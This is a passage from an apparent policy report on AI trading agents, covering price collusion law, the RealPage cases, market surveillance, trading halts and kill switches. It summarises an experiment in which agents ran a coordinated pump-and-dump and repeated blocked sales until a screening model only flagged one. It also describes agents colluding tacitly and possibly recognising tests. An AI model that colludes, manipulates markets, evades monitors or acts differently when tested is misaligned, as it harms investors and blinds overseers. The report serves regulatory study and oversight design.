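Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and concerted practices. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without a formal agreement. Under the European rules, as *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) explains, high prices alone are not an offence, and a company may adapt intelligently to what it sees its rivals doing. But it may not contact its rivals, even indirectly, to influence their conduct or reveal its plans if the aim or result is to distort competition.

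This rule has a practical basis as well as a legal one. Donald Turner, a US antitrust scholar, argued in 1962 that a company with few rivals can't sensibly choose a price without considering how they will respond. He said a court that banned this would have to order companies to ignore obvious facts or set prices itself. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a company has in effect accepted an offer when it keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same, and that fines would make it stop. US courts have mostly sided with Turner.

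The owners of the programs that learned to keep prices high in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, and of those that traded too little in Dou and colleagues' simulated market, would therefore probably not be breaking the law. The sellers that sent one another messages about prices in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment are much closer to an illegal agreement. Their total profit fell, but a price-fixing agreement is illegal in the US even if it fails. An employer is normally liable for prices that its staff fix with rivals, but it is much less certain that a company is liable when its AI agent makes such an agreement without being asked.

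The US Supreme Court decided in 2007 that investors can't bring antitrust claims that clearly conflict with securities regulation, so some coordination among traders may be left to the SEC alone. In the EU, Article 12(2)(a) treats collaborating to dominate the supply of an asset, or the demand for it, as manipulation if this fixes prices or creates other unfair trading conditions. Programs that learned separately to hold back would be hard to describe as collaborating.

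### Signals that rivals can read

Public announcements are difficult to classify because customers have a legitimate use for them. In the US airline case, the Department of Justice had to allege that the announcements amounted to a negotiation. EU law can apply earlier, since revealing plans to rivals may count as indirect contact. In 2016 the European Commission accepted commitments from 14 container shipping companies that had regularly announced intended price increases. The Commission was concerned that the announcements were more informative to rivals than to customers, who couldn't rely on the increases taking effect.

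An EU court ruling from the same year, *Eturas*, concerned travel agencies that used the same booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message about a cap on discounts and changed the software to apply it. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. Sending the message wasn't enough by itself to prove that an agency knew about it.

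Suppose a market maker's agent posts that a 10-cent spread is reasonable, and a rival's agent reads this and widens its own. The rival's software has received the signal, but perhaps no person at the firm has. *Eturas* doesn't settle whether the firm knew. Firms could receive their rivals' signals through agents and deny any knowledge of them if courts decide that it didn't, but a ruling that it did might make a firm responsible for every post its agent collects, including posts the firm would have ignored.

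### RealPage and shared software

RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of illegal agreement that competing landlords allegedly made by using it. One was to share confidential data, such as new leases and renewal offers, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. The other was to use a product that they knew would align their prices. On this theory, the landlords didn't need to make a deal directly with one another, because each had its own contract with RealPage. The Department also alleged that "guardrails" in the software overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's meetings.

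Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage generally may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in this settlement. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

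In separate class actions, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A jury might have tested the theory in the District of Columbia's own case, but the judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The settlements leave open whether using the same software is itself an agreement.

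A federal appeals court took a narrower view in a 2025 case about Las Vegas hotels. It held that the hotels didn't restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software, where the software didn't pass confidential information from one hotel to another. Trading agents that share a model and read only public prices look more like the hotels than the landlords in RealPage. They would be closer to the landlords if a software provider pooled several market makers' unpublished positions or planned quotes.

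The settlement's separate rules for training and use are relevant to trading agents because a model could pass one firm's secrets to another through its training, even if the two firms' prompts never mixed. But the 12-month limit wouldn't suit financial markets well, since many trading plans lose their value within days. The Department says the right limits depend on the industry.

### State laws on pricing algorithms

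California and New York have changed the rules for shared algorithms in different ways. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, is written to cover all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. Public data count, so a model that two market makers both ran on each other's quotes might meet the definition, if the law applies to securities trading.

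Users or distributors of an algorithm that meets the definition commit an offence only if they also take part in a conspiracy or coerce someone into adopting the recommended price. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* objects that existing law may already have covered such conduct. The more important change may be to lawsuits, because a complaint now has to make a conspiracy plausible but needn't include facts that tend to rule out independent action. That helps plaintiffs reach the stage where they can demand internal records, which for an AI agent could include its prompts and notes.

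New York's law goes further but covers only housing. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that collects prices or similar data from at least two landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other lease terms. It treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses these recommendations to set rents as having made an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed.

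The law took effect in December 2025, but a federal judge has since blocked part of it. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to show that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request. A similar law on trading agents' recommendations or public commentary could face the same challenge, although the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

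California has also moved away from requiring two parties. A law signed on 30 September 2026 lets prosecutors sue individual businesses over anticompetitive conduct, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). Its supporters presented it as a law against monopolies, though a firm whose agent quietly follows its rivals' spreads may not have a monopoly.

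### Proposals to change the rules

Joseph Harrington, a US economist, argued in 2018 that collusion by independent learning programs doesn't violate the Sherman Act but should be illegal. Courts look for communication between people partly because they can't see the strategies in people's heads, whereas a program's strategy can be tested. Harrington therefore proposed banning pricing programs with certain properties, such as rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for price cuts. Researchers would identify these properties by training programs in simulated markets and looking for properties that appear when prices are high but not when prices are competitive.

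Tran and Yu's method of copying a market and forcing one agent to cheat is close to the test this proposal needs. But most of their language models didn't punish price cuts, and Dou and colleagues' programs often earned extra profit through a learning mistake, so a ban on punishment would miss both. It could also catch a seller that simply matches its rivals' prices, which many shops promise to do. And a language model's strategy can change with one sentence in its prompt, so testing the model alone wouldn't show how a particular owner's agent behaves.

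Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in 2024 that regulators examine a seller's prices instead of its program. An auditor checks, for each price the seller charged, whether a different price would have earned more given what rivals were charging at the time. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller that matched its rival's monopoly price would fail, because undercutting would have earned more in that period. A seller that passes up extra profit month after month probably isn't competing. The test doesn't depend on punishment or communication, so it could also catch sellers that keep prices high by mistake.

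However, Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in the same year that prices can end up far above the competitive level even if one seller's program passes this type of test and its rival just responds as profitably as it can. The audit would also be harder in a stock market, because an auditor would have to estimate how a larger order would have moved the price, and noise trading could hide a small but steady profit from collusion.

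The legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in 2021 that manipulation rules based on intent can't deter misconduct by algorithms, because a program can't form a legal intent and its owner's may be impossible to prove. Basing liability on harm would solve that problem, but an owner could then be punished for an honest trade that happened to move the price. A duty of reasonable care, similar to the EU's "ought to have known" standard, wouldn't require proof of intent or punish owners who trade honestly and carefully. Owners can reasonably be expected to read what their agents publish, but not to predict how thousands of other agents will react to it.

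## How regulators watch and halt markets

Market-abuse law works only if someone notices suspicious trading and can connect it to an account. Exchanges, brokers and regulators search order records for it, usually after the price has moved. Other controls block individual orders or stop trading while a market is falling. Regulators designed these tools for people and conventional programs, and the tools mostly deal with traders' actions rather than the information they had read.

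### From an alert to a case

Suppose someone sells a small company's shares short at 10:00, then falsely posts at 10:20 that the SEC is investigating the company. Several hundred trading agents sell, the price drops 10%, and the short seller buys the shares back at 10:30.

Software at an exchange or broker would probably raise the first alert by flagging well-timed trades around sharp price moves. US brokers must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, generally within 30 days. In the EU, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires brokers and trading venues to send their national regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The EU reports cover cancelled orders as well as completed trades, which matters for detecting spoofing.

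Most alerts are false alarms because manipulation is rare. Suppose 15 of a broker's 150,000 agent accounts are manipulating prices, and the broker's software flags 90% of manipulators and 1% of honest accounts. It will flag about 14 manipulators and 1,500 honest customers, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. For this reason, EU rules require people to analyse alerts, but reviewers can handle only a limited number.

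US investigators can then search the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options. In the example, they could list every account at any broker that sold short before 10:20 and bought back soon afterwards. Firms have until the next morning to report, so investigators can use the database to reconstruct events but not to stop them. In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individuals' names, addresses and years of birth, so investigators must ask the broker who owns an account. The EU has no single equivalent, though a 2024 amendment requires national regulators to exchange order data from venues with substantial cross-border trading.

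The order records could lead investigators to the short seller, but they contain no posts. Investigators would need the social media platform's records to prove who wrote the false report, and the author may have used another name. The order records also don't show which language model, if any, chose each of the other sales. EU venues must record which person or algorithm inside a firm made an investment decision, but a customer's own agent works outside the firm, so the record would probably identify only the customer.

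### Limits on single orders

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers that provide access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. Their systems must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, have a clearly wrong price or size, or look like accidental duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, so a deceived trading agent can't switch them off.

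A broker's pre-trade checks fail if nobody connects them to its trading limits. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. One account involved had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

RTS 6, the EU's main set of standards for firms that trade by algorithm, requires similar limits, testing before use, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. It also requires a "kill functionality" that can cancel all of a firm's waiting orders on every venue. Cancelling waiting orders would do little to stop agents that sell at the best available price, because their orders trade immediately. A kill switch for trading agents also has to block new orders, and ideally new posts. Wang and Saxena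 cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

It is unclear how far RTS 6 covers a private customer who connects an agent to an ordinary brokerage account. The standards apply to investment firms, and most such customers aren't investment firms.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up that contained 711 warnings but showed only the first few without scrolling. Customers who approve dozens of their agents' trades may become just as careless.

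None of these limits would have prevented the simulated crash in which 400 agents sold shares in response to a false headline. Each agent placed an ordinary order to sell $30,000 worth of shares that its owner held.

### When trading stops

US exchanges pause trading in a single stock under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, and in all stocks if the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close.

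| Control | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single-share pause, large companies and some funds priced above $3 | 5% from the recent average price | Five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Single-share pause, other shares above $3 | 10% | Same |
| Single-share pause, shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | Same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
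| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | Same |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |

Some of the single-share limits double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. European venues set their own thresholds. A revised EU directive, which member states had until September 2025 to adopt, requires venues to publish the principles behind them.

A steady fall can avoid triggering the single-share pause, as it did in Wang and Saxena's headline runs. If a $100 share falls by $1 a minute, its five-minute average stays about $2.50 above the current price, so the share can fall 20% in 20 minutes without reaching the 5% limit.

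The market-wide halt responds only to falls. Under today's rules, it would have started in the 2010 flash crash, when the S&P 500 was briefly down more than 8%, but the threshold then was a 10% fall in a different index. It could not have stopped the jump after the false tariff headline of April 2025, because prices were rising.

Trading halts have had mixed results. US exchanges halted trading market-wide four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. On 24 August 2015, though, exchanges paused individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because market makers couldn't get reliable prices for those shares.

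China had the worst result with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again on the fourth, when it closed after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rule. Investors who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it started, and the two thresholds were so close together that the first halt made the second more likely. AI agents that know the thresholds could also decide to sell before a halt.

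### A scheme spread across ten agents

More generally, the controls on orders can miss a scheme whose steps each look acceptable. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied this on a virtual exchange with ten agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents could trade cryptocurrencies and futures, send public and private messages, and create their own coins. In each of eight runs, the agents acted in turn for 72 rounds.

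In four runs, a language model screened each agent's requests before they reached the exchange. It could allow, block or flag a request, but a flag only left a record. The screen received the requests, the agent's recent memory and up to five of the agent's earlier messages. It had no access to the agent's inbox or other agents' messages, and it couldn't block any messages.

One run shows how a scheme got around this:

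- In round 1, an agent called GoldenWhale created a coin named MOON and kept most of the supply. It privately asked CryptoGuru, a promoter, to create "community momentum".
- In round 2, CryptoGuru bought MOON and publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold. In private, it planned to sell in round 5. HappyTrader, a small investor, bought 1.77 million coins and cited the prediction.
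- In round 3, both organisers tried to sell and the screen blocked them, but they announced sales anyway. HappyTrader then sold half its coins.
- In rounds 49–52, the screen blocked four more attempts by GoldenWhale to sell. In round 53, it classified a similar request under a different heading and only flagged it. By the end of that round, GoldenWhale had no MOON left.

The blocked sales in round 3 still affected the market, because HappyTrader reacted to messages about trades that never took place. Blocking the later sales didn't end the scheme, because each decision applied to one request and GoldenWhale could try again.

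Across the four screened runs, the screen classified 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious. It blocked 503 of these, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266.

| Suspected conduct | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | 45.8% |
| Exploiting a thin market | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messages | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 11.2% |
| Trading with oneself to fake activity | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | 0 of 41 requests |

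The screen blocked most often where a single request could reveal the scheme, such as a coin's creator selling their own holding. It blocked coordination much less often, which is visible only when comparing several agents. But these block rates don't measure accuracy, because the same model decided both what was suspicious and what to block.

The experiment can't show that trading agents invent such schemes, because Li and colleagues told GoldenWhale to launch a coin, recruit the promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. They also gave MOON as an example name. The agents chose only the wording, timing and individual trades. In their prompts, the researchers told the small investors to trust confident claims.

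It also doesn't show that anyone lost money. HappyTrader's cash fell by $4,000 when it bought and rose by about $4,100 when it sold half, so it may have come out ahead. It's unclear from the logs whether the exchange carried out a particular flagged request. GoldenWhale gained 5–9% in the two screened runs with rising crypto prices and 28–65% in the two unscreened ones. The screen may have limited its profit, but two runs of each kind are too few to tell.

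Unlike this screen, real investigators can put the orders together afterwards. A broker can do this for its own customers, and regulators can use the US audit trail to do it for customers of all brokers, but neither set of records includes the messages. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a screen that carries unresolved suspicion forward from one request to later ones and to other accounts. Such a screen would risk treating an innocent trader as a suspect for having dealt with a suspected account.

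### What the records leave out

Regulators can see from order records when many accounts sell together, but not whether the cause was herding or correlated errors. Fayaz and colleagues could separate the two only because they had a comparison group of isolated agents. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know what each agent had read, and no general rule requires customers to keep their agents' prompts. Trading pauses work the same way whether the cause is herding or correlated errors.

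The evidence of false commentary is split between the posts and the trades, and different organisations hold each. Article 16 requires venues and firms that arrange or carry out trades to report suspicious trading, but it doesn't require this of social media companies. An exchange may notice that a price moved before any official news but have no record of the post that moved it. Agents that repeat the claim in good faith make the original post harder to trace, because investigators have to find it among hundreds of copies.

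Tacit collusion may trigger no alert. Wide spreads and cautious orders don't cause sudden price moves, so they don't set off order limits or trading pauses. Regulators can at least see spreads. Christie and Schultz found the missing odd eighths on NASDAQ from quotes alone, and a regulator could likewise check how rivals respond when one market maker narrows its spread. Informed traders that limit the size of their orders, like the programs in Dou and colleagues' market, are much harder to find, because a regulator would have to know what they knew about the asset's fundamental value and that their orders should have been larger.

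### What officials have said

The Bank of England's public position changed over about a year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That December, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, said AI could increase systemic risk through uniform models and high speed, among other things.

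By April 2026 the Bank of England was preparing to simulate herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and that it was probably unrealistic to have a person oversee everything they do. She asked whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a "market meltdown".

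Breeden's speech is probably the source of the meltdown warning that Wang and Saxena cite. Breeden asked what protection might be needed but did not forecast a crash. The speech also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

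In a speech on 11 November 2026, *Principals and Agents*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month, the Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). In an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so these figures aren't specific to trading.

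US officials have said less about agents as a group. On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about brokers that let customers trade through AI agents. They asked whether the SEC had studied herding, whether it had assessed the danger of agents acting on rumours or manipulated information, and whether it needed new powers. They also urged it to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. They requested answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August and noted that such a letter is a request rather than a subpoena.

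In May 2026, SEC Chairman Atkins compared the agency's general role to that of a referee, who shouldn't pick the winning team (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists agents that carry out trades among the emerging uses of AI in its January 2026 post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, and asks firms for feedback to inform later guidance.

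### Testing agents as a population

A regulator or large broker could check how similarly agents trade as a group. Suppose each of N agents has a daily net order that averages zero and has variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ. The variance of their combined order is:

Var(total) = Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If a typical order is 100 shares and 1,000 agents trade independently, their combined order is typically about 3,200 shares. If the agents' orders have a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the combined order is typically about 22,600 shares. Such a weak correlation would be hard to notice between two accounts, but it makes the group's trading seven times as variable. A test on the whole population can therefore find a danger that checks on individual accounts miss.

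The test can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct judgement. A limit on correlation would therefore penalise agents that all buy after a true report. It might also lead owners to add random trades, which did not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation.

A better test would give many agents the same false headline in simulated accounts and measure how many sell, much as Wang and Saxena did with three models. Regulators could also vary the price and the number of agents. Breeden said the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Results from these tests would soon be out of date, because developers update models and owners rewrite prompts. Agents may also recognise a test, as Gemini apparently did when it read about a famous hoax.

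Breeden also raised the possibility of giving agents public goals, such as stability. An agent's owner would have little reason to accept this voluntarily if it meant selling later than everyone else.

Regulators may use AI to monitor markets. Breeden proposed combining written and numerical data, possibly in a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the financial system. Language models could also help match posts with trades, which takes people a long time. But a surveillance model could make the same errors as the trading agents. If it also classifies a false report as true, it may label the resulting sales a normal reaction to news.

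### Labelling agents

An identifier attached to each order could show whether an agent placed it, and perhaps which model the agent used and on whose authority it acted. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee wants firms to be able to establish most of this. After a sudden fall in prices, investigators could use the identifiers to measure the agents' share of the selling within a day or so, instead of inferring it from the timing.

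India already requires brokers to tag algorithmic orders with an identifier from the exchange, under rules its securities regulator issued in February 2025. Customers who write their own programs have to register them only if they send more than ten orders a second, a threshold the exchanges set. A language model that takes four minutes to decide would stay far below that rate, so rules for trading agents would need a different threshold, such as the amount of money they control.

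Labels have drawbacks too. Brokers would have to change their systems, and customers would lose some privacy. A manipulator could leave the label off or type in the agent's orders by hand. Regulators would have to keep labels confidential, because fast firms that saw them could learn how a popular model behaves and trade ahead of it. Labels also don't show what an agent read. To preserve that information, owners or brokers would have to keep prompts and outputs for some time, which would be expensive and would expose customers' financial details if someone stole the records.

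### Stopping every agent at once

Unlike an ordinary trading halt, a market-wide stop for AI agents would leave other traders free to buy. A similar freeze worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation. In a real market, though, it would also stop any agents that were buying, much as automatic stops took market makers out of the market in 2010.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar doubts among experts from banks, technology companies and universities. Some worried that a kill switch could shut down an essential service, such as payments, along with the faulty system. They also discussed whether agents might act too quickly for the people who must decide when to use the switch. Others questioned whether AI poses risks that older trading algorithms don't, though members noted that AI is less predictable and operates at a larger scale. These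 were the members' views, not the Bank's policy.

Stopping the agents would also require identifying them and deciding whether a program that only recommends trades counts as an agent. Owners could get around the stop by placing the orders themselves. If owners expected a stop, their agents might sell early to avoid it, as investors in China had reason to do.

Brokers could act on a smaller scale without a market-wide list. A broker could slow its customers' agents when their combined selling of one share becomes unusually heavy, while still letting them buy. Kohli's simulation supports capping total trading, and a gradual limit gives agents less reason to rush than a complete stop does. But each broker sees only its own customers. If 20 brokers each had 20 agents selling the same share, every broker might miss the pattern, so they would have to share totals with one another or with an exchange.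 Customers whose agents had to wait would also lose money if the bad news turned out to be true.
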